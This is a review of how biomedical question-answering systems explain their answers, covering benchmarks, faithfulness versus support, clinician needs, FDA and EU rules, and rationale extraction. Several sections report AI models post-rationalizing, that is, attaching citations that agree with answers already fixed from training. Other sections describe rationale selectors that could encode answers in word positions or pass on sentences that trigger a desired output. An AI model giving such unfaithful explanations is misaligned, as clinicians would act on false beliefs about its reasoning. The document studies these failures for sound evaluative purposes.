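# Explaining answers from biomedical question-answering models: what clinicians need and what current methods provide

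## Biomedical question answering and the kinds of explanation it offers

Biomedical question answering is the automatic answering of questions about medicine and biology. A search engine such as PubMed, the main index of the biomedical literature, returns a list of papers, whereas a question-answering system returns an answer, which may be "yes", the name of a drug, or several paragraphs. This can save a lot of time. *Biomedical Question Answering* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that an expert needs four hours to answer a complex medical query with a search engine. The survey covers scientific questions about published findings, clinical questions about patient care, the public's questions about their own health, and examination questions. The most common clinical question is which drug to choose for a condition, which accounts for 11% of clinical questions.

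In 2021 Jin and colleagues listed the lack of explanations among the field's main problems, because few systems offered anything beyond the answer. Explanations are now common, since current language models write out their reasoning unprompted and systems that search the literature attach citations. In the broad sense, an explanation is anything a system displays with its answer to show why it gave that answer or why the reader should believe it. A justification is an explanation meant to give the reader grounds for believing the answer and acting on it. A doctor can therefore judge an explanation by whether it shows what produced the answer and by whether it gives good reason to think the answer is right. An explanation can do one without the other, and papers on the subject often fail to distinguish the two.

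### The test sets

Three public collections of questions recur in this literature. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) has 1,000 items with expert labels. Its questions are the titles of papers, to be answered yes, no or maybe from the abstract with its conclusion removed. BioASQ is a yearly competition on questions from biomedical experts. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that this year's 280 new questions called for a paragraph-length answer and, for most types, a short exact one. Systems answered the questions both with and without passages that experts had selected. MedQA, introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), has 12,723 multiple-choice questions in English from medical board examinations. Most describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step.

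A high score on such a test is weak evidence about how a system reached its answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal (*From Small to Large*, 2026) point out that a model can pick the right option by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training data, and that all three earn the same mark. When they removed the answer options, the mean accuracy of fourteen current models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. When they instead showed the models only the options, the strongest could reconstruct about one question in four. This suggests some memorization, but those models' accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. Memorization is therefore probably not the main source of the high scores, though the options themselves help a good deal.

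### Three designs

The simplest design is a reader, a model that receives a question and a text and either picks the answer out of the text or uses the text to choose between yes, no and maybe. For PubMedQA, Jin and colleagues used BioBERT, a fairly small language model with extra training on biomedical articles. They ran the question and abstract through the network as one string, and a final layer turned the network's summary of that string into a probability for each of the three answers. The best version reached 68.1% accuracy, against 78.0% for a single human and 55.2% for answering yes every time. Because the reader receives the relevant text with the question, the natural way to explain its answer is to point to part of that text. In one example from the dataset, the question is whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and the supporting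 sentence, which gives rates of 16% and 33%, is highlighted.

A large language model can also answer without consulting any text, using what it learned in training, which researchers call closed-book answering. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen configurations of such models on all 1,273 English MedQA test questions, with no retrieval, browsing or tools. Accuracy ranged from 78.32% to 96.86%. In 2020, the best method that Jin and colleagues tried on MedQA scored 36.7%, even though it could search 18 textbooks. A closed-book model has no passage to highlight or search results to cite. It can offer written reasoning, which it generates in the same way as the answer. Freyer and colleagues also tested thirteen "decision models", a newer type that returns a choice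 and a probability for each option, with no prose. When these models gave an answer a probability of at least 0.90, it was wrong between 1.71% and 12.77% of the time, depending on the model. Such a probability can help a doctor decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't explain the answer.

The third design, retrieval-augmented generation, searches first and then writes the answer. In *PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026), for example, a language model proposes subject headings from PubMed's controlled vocabulary and combines them into a query. It then inspects the titles and abstracts of the results, drops irrelevant or redundant headings, and searches again. Once the query is good enough, the model reads the articles in small batches, keeps the relevant passages, and stops when they cover the question. Finally, it writes an answer with in-text citations. On PubMedQA, this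 method raised GPT-4o's score from 75.20% with no search to 78.32%, whereas a single unrefined search lowered it to 73.28%.

Most entrants in BioASQ 2026 used some version of this third design, whose explanations look most like what a doctor would expect from a colleague, a claim with a paper to back it. But a model that is given passages does not necessarily use them. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without retrieval across five open-weight models and ten datasets and found that retrieval usually added only one or two points. They attributed this mainly to the models making poor use of the evidence they received. The models were not the strongest now available, and searching PubMed helped noticeably more on one dataset, BioASQ's open-ended questions.

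BioASQ's own results suggest the same. Without the experts' passages, the top systems still scored between 0.935 and 1.000 out of 1 on yes/no questions, but the best retrieved passages overlapped with the experts' choices at only about 0.1 out of 1. These figures are preliminary, the experts have yet to add good passages they missed, and different passages can support the same answer. Even so, the results are roughly what one would expect if many of the right answers came from training and the search results played a minor part.

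### An invented example: drug A

In an invented example, an abstract reports a trial in which 400 stroke patients took either drug A or a placebo. Recurrent stroke occurred in 12% of the patients on drug A and 18% of those on placebo, and major bleeding occurred in 4% and 2%, respectively. The trial enrolled nobody over 80. A doctor asks a question-answering system whether an 84-year-old patient should take drug A, and the system answers yes.

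The abstract shows that drug A led to six fewer recurrent strokes and two more major bleeds per hundred patients, and that the trial has no direct evidence about anyone of this patient's age. The answer might still be right, but the abstract alone does not settle it. Doctors often have to extend results to people whom trials left out, and there may be other evidence on drug A in the very old. The following four explanations might accompany the same "yes".

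| Explanation | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted sentence | The abstract, with one sentence marked: "Recurrent stroke occurred in 12% of patients on drug A and 18% on placebo." |
| Heat map over words | The abstract, with "recurrent stroke", "12%" and "18%" in dark red, "bleeding" in pale pink, and "80" with no colour at all |
| Paragraph of reasoning | "Drug A cuts recurrent stroke by a third, and the increase in bleeding is small. Older patients have the most to lose from a second stroke, so the benefit outweighs the risk." |
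| Citation | "Drug A prevents recurrent stroke in patients over 80", with a link to the abstract |

The highlighted sentence is accurate but omits both the bleeding and the age limit. The paragraph's arithmetic is correct (six is a third of eighteen), but it describes a doubling of major bleeding as small, and nothing in the abstract supports its remark about older patients. The cited paper exists but does not contain the claim.

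The heat map's meaning is less obvious. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) treats every explanation as a combination of evidence from the model and a person's interpretation of that evidence. In the heat map, the evidence is a number for each word, which the software displays as colour. The interpretation is that the dark words drove the answer, which can be false even when the numbers are correct.

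### Faithfulness, plausibility and support

The standard terms, faithfulness and plausibility, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Of the four explanations of the drug A answer, the paragraph is probably the most plausible because it reads like a colleague thinking aloud, but that is no evidence about its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the reader acts on a false belief about how the model works. They also think that perfect faithfulness is unattainable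 and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and kind of input.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the hypothetical example of a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the maps that highlight words and dismiss those that highlight punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though every map misstates what the model relied on.

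Neither term covers whether a source supports a claim. A cited source supports a claim if a competent reader of the source would conclude that the claim is true. This definition follows a test that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) describe in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They put "According to" and the source in front of a statement and ask whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. "According to the abstract, fewer patients on drug A had a recurrent stroke" passes. "According to the abstract, drug A prevents recurrent stroke in patients over 80" fails, which a reader can tell from the sentence about enrolment alone. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately treat the quality of the source as a separate matter, so even a badly run trial can support a claim. A doctor who wants good grounds therefore needs support from a source that is credible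 and relevant to the patient.

Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean support, or something close to it. BioASQ's task on summarizing clinical cases, for instance, scores "faithfulness" as factual consistency. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) object to this usage in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and distinguish a citation's correctness, which is support, from its faithfulness. Their formal definition still requires a faithful citation to support the answer, so it excludes a citation to a text that led to the answer but does not support it. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition has no such requirement. It is more convenient here because an explanation that accurately describes a bad process can still count as faithful.

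The highlighted sentence about drug A could be a faithful explanation of the system's answer but poor grounds for treating an 84-year-old. Suppose an engineer deletes the sentence on recurrent stroke from the abstract and the system's answer changes to no. When the engineer restores that sentence and deletes the one on age or the one on bleeding instead, the answer stays yes. The highlight is then faithful, or close to it, because the answer depends on the stroke figures. It is poor grounds for treatment because it omits the facts about age and bleeding, which should make the doctor hesitate. The highlight is still useful, because the doctor can infer from it that the system will probably also answer yes for a patient of 91, or for one who had a major bleed last month.

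Prediction of this kind can serve as a test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer foresee the model's behaviour on related cases. Their opening illustration is close to the drug A case: two heart patients differ only in age, the model's answer changes between them, and a faithful explanation ought therefore to have mentioned age. In the experiment, a second language model saw one case and the first model's answer to it, and had to predict the first model's answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

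gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the gain is 5 points out of a possible 20, or 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, some medical and some not, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. So the explanations were informative about the models, but most of the predictors' errors remained. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the next case wrong after seeing the explanation. The cases were short profiles with a yes-or-no outcome, much simpler than a doctor's question about a treatment, and the predictors were language models rather than doctors.

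In the opposite case, an explanation gives good grounds for the answer but is unfaithful to how the model reached it. Suppose the system had written this instead: "Yes, with caution. In the trial, drug A lowered recurrent stroke from 18% to 12% and raised major bleeding from 2% to 4%. The trial enrolled nobody over 80, so its use in this patient is a matter of judgement." Every statement about the trial matches the abstract, and these are the right things to weigh, even if another doctor would weigh them differently. But suppose the model answered "yes" because its training data contained many favourable remarks about similar drugs, and would have done so even if the abstract had reported more strokes on drug A than on placebo.

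Wallat and colleagues found this in real systems and call it post-rationalization, where the model has its answer from training and then attaches a document that agrees. In their example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The citation is correct, but it would look the same whether or not the model had used the page. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a smaller model and a stricter control, and found a rate of roughly one in seven on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Neither experiment used medical questions, and the gap between the two figures suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model and the measurement method.

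For the doctor with the 84-year-old patient, the unfaithful paragraph is the more useful of the two explanations because the doctor can check the answer by opening the abstract and comparing the numbers. This check works regardless of how the model reached its "yes". But the paragraph doesn't help the doctor judge whether to trust the system's answer for the next patient, when it may answer "yes" even though the evidence points the other way.

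## What clinicians need to see, and what regulators require

### What clinicians ask

The doctor in the drug A example wants help with a treatment, which is also the most common reason real doctors consult an AI tool. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson and colleagues published the first large study of such use in *JAMA*. They examined the questions US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature and attaches citations. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. The service's monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

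Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes how researchers used a language model to sort questions by purpose and topic. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports the results for 38.8 million questions. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions, drug information for 14.1%, and diagnosis for only 13.9%.

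Researchers don't usually test the systems on questions in these proportions. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, points out that most published evaluations concern diagnosis or examination questions, so the tools' reliability on questions about treatment choice or dosing is largely unknown. Researchers at the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy (*UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, 2026) found errors in OpenEvidence's answers about medications, including a dangerously high dose and misread research.

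The *JAMA* study describes only use, with no data on whether the answers were correct, changed treatment, or improved patient outcomes. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and Jeannot adds that the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. The study covers one product in one country (Gesund.at reports that OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU in spring 2026, but gives no reason). The low share of diagnostic questions could partly reflect what people think OpenEvidence is for, since some doctors in the interviews below took their diagnostic questions to general chatbots instead.

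The study's most important finding for anyone designing an explanation is that a large share of questions fell outside the asker's specialty, from 35% to 88% depending on the specialty. The share was highest in emergency medicine, but that figure probably overstates how unfamiliar the topics were, because emergency doctors treat heart attacks and overdoses every week even though these belong to cardiology and toxicology.

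A stroke specialist who asks about drug A already knows how similar drugs performed in other trials, whether a doubling of major bleeding is usual for the class, and how often such trials leave out the very old. The specialist would probably notice a wrong answer, so a bare "yes" might be enough. A doctor from another field has little to go on besides the answer and its justification, so the justification has to supply much of what the specialist already knows.

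That doctor is also less able to judge the justification. Anyone with medical training can open the abstract and confirm that it reports 12% and 18%. It takes more knowledge to judge whether the abstract was the right source to cite, because nothing in it would show that a larger trial found no benefit or that specialists abandoned the drug years ago. Jeannot expects this to increase automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Jeannot also repeats a warning from the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study that a reference doesn't guarantee that the system interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient.

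### What clinicians say they want

Several research groups have interviewed clinicians about the tools they use or might use. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports interviews of about half an hour each with fifteen primary care physicians, eight Dutch and seven American, in the first half of 2025. The sample probably contains few sceptics, because all fifteen had already used a language model at work, a third had a significant role or special expertise in IT, and most of the Americans came through the researchers' own contacts.

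Some of these doctors used a language model in place of a specialist. One Dutch GP explained that he would otherwise have sent a question to the nearby hospital and waited a couple of days for the reply, while the model's suggestions came at once. But he could no longer ask a colleague who knows the field "why?" or "how sure are you?", so an explanation has to include the reasons and the degree of certainty that the colleague would have given.

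Another Dutch GP could not work out what was wrong with a very sick woman of 60. With her consent, he described the case to a language model, which suggested a rare systemic disease. He looked the disease up in his guidebook and found that the suggestion was right. He could not have thought of the disease himself, but once he had the name, he could recognise it using a source he trusted. Many diagnostic questions have answers that are easier to check than to find. This is mostly not true of the question about drug A, because a doctor can't look up in a guidebook whether this particular 84-year-old should take the drug. Doctors may also be readier to tell an interviewer about successes like this one.

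An American internist and chief digital officer wanted to see the model's reasoning, particularly why one diagnosis might be more likely than another. He hoped to learn from it, since he knew that doctors tend to favour whatever comes easily to mind. An explanation that lists only the evidence for the preferred diagnosis would not meet his request, because the same facts may fit the alternatives equally well.

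In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve doctors and watched them work through complex written cases with AI while thinking aloud. All but one of the doctors were 35 or younger. Seven used ordinary chat in a first round. The researchers then designed fourteen variations of a visual display, and the other five doctors tried the chat and compared the displays.

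The doctors readily typed in detailed descriptions of the cases, then skimmed the reply, picked out one thing that confirmed what they were thinking, and moved on. They treated the model as a reference source, even for questions that required weighing several factors. They examined its reasoning more critically when a display let them compare the parts at a glance. They also engaged more when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. They disliked opening one layer of a display to reach another, and found voice distracting.

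Results from twelve young doctors working on invented cases are weak evidence for general conclusions. Still, the skimming suggests a problem with explanations several paragraphs long, and with citations whose weaknesses are visible only to someone who opens them. A doctor looking for confirmation will find it in the paragraph about drug A ("cuts recurrent stroke by a third") and may never reach the remark about older patients.

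The remaining interviews concern predictive software, which gives a risk or a category rather than an answer in words. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care, and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Beside each warning, the screen showed two lists of the three factors that had contributed most to it, one from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, one method ranked first the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, and the other method did not list that sign.

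This disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much, as long as the warning was accurate. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases, and wanted them to be clear, plausible and actionable. They also thought explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once people have learned from experience that it works.

Two problems limit how reassuring this is. First, the researchers chose only cases in which the warning was right, so the interviews cannot show how clinicians would react to a convincing explanation of a false one. Second, none of the fourteen had used an AI-driven tool of this kind, so their view that explanations matter less with time was a forecast about their own behaviour. The forecast is sensible, because a nurse who has seen two hundred accurate warnings has better evidence than any list of factors. But someone who asks OpenEvidence about a different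 disease each day, often outside their own field, may never build such a record for any one kind of question.

### Where clinicians disagree

Clinicians disagree most clearly about uncertainty. The doctors whom Rahdari and colleagues observed disliked probabilistic language in every format. But Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that psychologists at a Danish online clinic welcomed it. They tried a model that used patients' questionnaires to estimate which of four conditions, such as depression or panic disorder, the clinic should treat. For each condition, the screen showed a probability, a plot whose spread showed how uncertain that probability was, and the answers that counted for and against the condition. The psychologists found that this matched how they think about ambiguous cases.

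The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. The Danish clinic showed uncertainty as a picture, and the doctors in the other study preferred visual displays to text. The work also differs, since a psychologist screening patients before an interview can leave a question open, whereas a hospital doctor often has to make a decision. The psychologists were willing to rely on the model only for low-risk steps such as this screening, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk.

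They also asked for ongoing data on the model's performance. Kelly and colleagues distinguish between trust based on following a system's reasoning and trust based on its results. An explanation of a single answer can't show these results, so developers have to publish them separately.

Rahdari and colleagues found that how deeply doctors engaged with the AI varied with their thinking style, and concluded that no single format suits everyone.

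None of these interviews shows that the features people asked for lead to better decisions. A clinician who likes plausible explanations will also like a plausible explanation of a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference, and more trust is only good if the system is trustworthy. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without it. Interviews are better for finding out what clinicians would look for or ignore.

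### A checklist of needs

The interviews and the *JAMA* editorial's warning suggest six questions a clinician needs to be able to answer. The table applies them to the 84-year-old patient.

| The clinician's question | What would help with drug A |
|---|---|
| Where does this claim come from? | A link to the trial, with the sentence that reports the stroke figures |
| How strong is the evidence? | One trial of 400 patients, the margin of error, and any other trials of the drug |
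| Does it fit my patient? | A statement that the trial enrolled nobody over 80 |
| How sure is the system? | A probability, or a plain "this is a close call", and a record of how often such statements prove right |
| What would change the answer? | The facts that would tip it, such as an earlier major bleed |
| Can I check this in the time I have? | The points above in a few lines beside the answer |

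None of the four explanations for drug A conveys how uncertain the trial's result is. If the 400 patients were split evenly between the treatments, there were 24 recurrent strokes on drug A and 36 on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 13 fewer strokes per hundred patients on drug A to one more. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit and, just barely, with none. A doctor who sees only "12% versus 18%" will probably think the evidence is stronger than it is, even if the citation and the highlighted sentence are accurate.

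A system's confidence in its answer differs from the strength of the evidence behind it. A model could assign a high probability to the correct answer that the evidence on drug A in the very old is weak. If the answer comes with a single number, the doctor has to guess which of the two it measures. The doctor also needs to know how often answers with similar confidence scores have been right, since Freyer and colleagues found that answers given with high probability were wrong much more often for some models than for others.

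"What would change the answer?" can also mean two things. The doctor may want to know which facts ought to matter, which is a medical question that a good textbook could answer. Or the doctor may want to know which facts would have made this system answer differently, and only a faithful explanation can help with that. The questions about source, strength and fit, by contrast, concern the quality of the justification.

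Clinicians' limited time restricts how many of these questions an explanation can answer. Each added answer gives them more to read, and the doctors in Rahdari and colleagues' study were already skimming. For drug A, if there is room for only two facts besides the answer, the age limit and the increase in bleeding are probably more useful than a second paragraph in favour.

### The American rule: can the clinician review the basis?

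In the United States, the quality of a justification can help decide whether software counts as a medical device, and so whether it has to meet the requirements for devices. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026). The text that the FDA (2026) issued on January 29 replaced a version only three weeks old. It is non-binding, but it tells developers how the agency currently reads the law. Software escapes regulation as a device under this exclusion only if it meets all of four conditions:

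1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

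A system that answers written questions from published papers easily meets the condition on images and signals, but the others are less straightforward. The FDA distinguishes software that informs a professional's judgement from software that replaces or directs it, and software that gives a specific directive fails the condition on recommendations. Where only one option is clinically appropriate, however, the agency says it will not enforce the device requirements on software that offers just that option and meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The flat "yes" about drug A is harder to defend, because another doctor could reasonably decide against the drug for a patient of 84.

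In another example, the FDA would extend the same leniency to software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis from clinical guidelines, but not if the software used information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. What a closed-book language model learned in training seems to fit that description, at least when the model cites nothing. However, the example concerns radiology reports, and applying it to question answering is an inference.

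Independent review is the condition that bears directly on explanations. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and explain in plain language how its developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten, another law firm, adds that the software should present relevant facts about the patient, and what else is known and unknown, so that professionals can apply their own judgement. An analysis in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of the process the software automates. A justification that suffices in an outpatient clinic might therefore fail in a resuscitation room, where clinicians have no time to read it.

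The account of how developers built and validated the algorithm describes the whole system, so it would be the same for every question a doctor asks. It resembles the performance data that the Danish psychologists wanted. The knowns and unknowns are specific to each answer. For drug A, they would have to include the absence of anyone over 80, which only the cautious version ("Yes, with caution") mentions.

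The FDA has no separate test for generative models, according to Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026). The agency judges statistical models, hand-written rules and generative AI by the role the output plays in a decision and by whether a clinician can independently assess its basis. A language model can therefore qualify for the exclusion even though its developers cannot trace how it reached an answer.

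On the most natural reading, the American rule requires a justification, meaning evidence that the professional can use to reach a view without relying on the software. A good summary of the right trial provides this, whatever happened inside the model. The rule could also be read more strictly, so that "the basis" of a recommendation means what the recommendation actually depends on, but the first reading better fits the condition's stated purpose of preventing undue reliance. On the stricter reading, a citation that the model added after its answer was fixed would not qualify, even if the cited paper fully supported the answer.

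Under the law, the exclusion depends on what the software is intended to enable, which may differ from how doctors use it. Even if a developer provides an accurate summary, a link to every source and a list of unknowns, doctors may just skim for a confirming phrase. Whether the FDA would count that against the developer probably depends on how plainly the design encourages it. The exclusion also applies only to software for health professionals, so it does not cover systems that advise patients.

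American medical boards are likely to hold doctors responsible if they rely on a wrong answer. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its advice, but still expects them to justify their own decisions.

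### The European rules: what can the patient demand?

European law also gives patients a claim to an explanation. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) illustrates how hard it can be to give one. In its example, a radiologist's software marks a spot on a lung scan as 87% likely to be malignant and adds a heat map of the regions it gave most weight. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises that she knows the result and the regions, but not why the software reached that result.

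The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. According to Ankolekar, it requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to give the people affected clear and meaningful explanations of decisions the system helped shape. Many clinical systems will count as high-risk, particularly those that EU law already treats as medical devices.

This description probably overstates patients' rights under the EU AI Act. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. Most medical software becomes high-risk by a different route, because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Article 13 is more relevant to such software. It requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A literature-search tool that is neither a medical device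 nor on the Annex III list would fall outside both provisions.

The dates are also not fully settled. In March 2026, Ankolekar described the Act's obligations as phasing in through 2027. But the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems, so those for medical devices may begin after 2027.

Where the AI Act does not apply, a patient may turn to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Article 22 protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing", including through a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. But a doctor usually makes the final decision, so most clinical AI falls outside Article 22. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight that should protect patients also weakens their claim to an explanation. That oversight may also offer little protection,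 because a doctor who has deferred to the software can only pass on its conclusion.

These provisions require different kinds of explanation. Information about the logic behind an automated decision has to be faithful, because a persuasive account of some other logic would not answer the patient's request. Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. If a doctor prescribed drug A after reading the system's answer, an honest explanation would cover what the system contributed and why the doctor agreed, and only the first part depends on knowing how the system works. Article 13 is closest to the clinician's checklist, because interpreting an output properly requires knowing how reliable it is and for which patients.

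Ankolekar points out that neither the AI Act nor the privacy law defines a meaningful explanation in clinical practice. She proposes that patients should learn what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations (for instance, poorer performance in certain groups), and what the alternatives are. She would judge an explanation by whether patients can answer those questions after the appointment. Her list overlaps with what clinicians need but leaves out the source of the claim, which would be of little use to most patients.

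## Marking the passages an answer rests on: rationale extraction

The highlighted sentence about drug A is a rationale, the part of the input text that a system marks as the basis of its answer. Rationales suit a doctor with little time because they come straight from the paper and take a few seconds to read. How the system chose a rationale determines what the doctor can conclude from it. Developers can train a model to mark what experts would mark, build a system that selects text first and answers only from the selection, or ask a language model to quote the sentences it relied on.

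### Training on passages that experts marked

Evidence Inference is a collection of full articles about randomized trials. Each question names a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, and the model must decide whether the article reports a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant effect. Annotators marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) included it as one of seven datasets in *ERASER*, a public benchmark for rationales. Because the original marks did not always cover all the evidence, they had medical doctors mark all of it in some of the articles.

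Their best system for this dataset had two parts. The first, a BERT language model, learned from the experts' marks to pick out evidence sentences, and the second learned to answer from such sentences alone. The system's answers had an F1 score of 0.708 out of 1, but the overlap between its marks and the experts' scored only 0.468. F1 combines the share of the system's choices that were right with the share of the right choices that it found. An older system with the same design but simpler networks scored 0.471 for answers and 0.123 for overlap.

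Two other expert-marked collections shaped early work. SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts in which annotators marked the sentences that support or refute each claim. In BioASQ, experts select snippets for each question.

Training on such marks teaches a model where an expert would look, but does not by itself guarantee that the answer came from there. If one program answers the question about drug A and a second, trained on expert marks, highlights the abstract, the highlight could match an expert's exactly even though the first program ignored the highlighted sentence. DeYoung and colleagues' system avoided this problem because its second part received only what the first part selected.

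### Selecting first and answering from the selection

Expert marks are slow and costly to collect. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, found a way to do without them. Their system has a generator, which selects words from the text, and an encoder, which receives only those words and makes the prediction. The two train together on ordinary examples with known answers, and training tries to minimize a single cost:

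cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected text)

The developer sets the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂. λ₁ discourages the generator from selecting the whole text, and λ₂ favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. When the system predicted appearance ratings from beer reviews, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, although its training data did not mark those sentences.

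This kind of training is unstable. The generator either selects a word or does not, so the usual method of making small adjustments does not work directly, and the system has to try out random selections to learn which ones help. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, replaced it with three separate steps:

1. Train a model on the full text and use it only to score how important each word is.
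2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new model to answer from the kept text alone.

The guarantee holds even if the importance scores are quite wrong about the first model, because the final answer comes from the new model, which receives only the kept text. On the abstracts in Evidence Inference, Jain and colleagues kept a tenth of the text, or about 35 words and word fragments. The best version scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.73 for a model that read the full abstract and 0.53 for Lei and colleagues' method. Individual runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, so it is hard to estimate how much selecting text first lowers the score.

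If such a system highlighted the stroke sentence for drug A, the doctor could be certain that the answering step had received only that sentence from the abstract, and nothing about bleeding or age. This is a stronger guarantee than most explanations offer, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover why the system selected that text or how the answering step used it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe two ways in which this gap can mislead a reader. In one, the selector predicts the answer itself and encodes it in the positions of the words it selects, for instance by taking words from the start of the text for "yes" and from the end for "no". The answering step can then get the answer from the positions without using the words' meaning. To test whether this was possible, they tried to predict several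 systems' answers from the positions of the selected words alone. For news articles with four possible topics, they succeeded up to 42% of the time, against 25% by guessing. On Evidence Inference the improvement over guessing was small, at 33.5% for Lei and colleagues' method and 38.9% for Jain and colleagues', against 33.3% by guessing. Even if the positions predicted the answers well, that would not prove that the answering step used them.

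The other failure seems more worrying for medicine, because the highlight would look sensible. Suppose the abstract names the manufacturer of drug A, and the selector has learned that this company's trials usually end in a "yes". It could then pass on the stroke sentence simply because that sentence reliably makes the answering step output "yes". The doctor would see a relevant sentence, and the answering step would have received no other text, but the manufacturer's name would have determined the answer.

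Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose a different order. The model first answers from the full text, a selector then finds a passage that serves as evidence for that answer, and a check confirms that the model gives the same answer from the passage alone. This preserves the original model's accuracy. The doctor can read the highlight as evidence for an answer already given, which is a weaker claim than saying the answer came from the highlighted words.

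### Asking a language model for quotations

Current language models can supply quotations without special training. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the titles and abstracts of 200 trials and asked whether each trial had admitted patients with localized or metastatic disease. In one condition, the models also had to provide a word-for-word quotation as evidence.

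A simple program can search the source for each quotation. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* describes a strict search, which ignores only capitals and spacing, and a looser one that also ignores punctuation. A quotation found only by the looser search probably just has a different kind of dash. One found by neither is probably a paraphrase or an invention.

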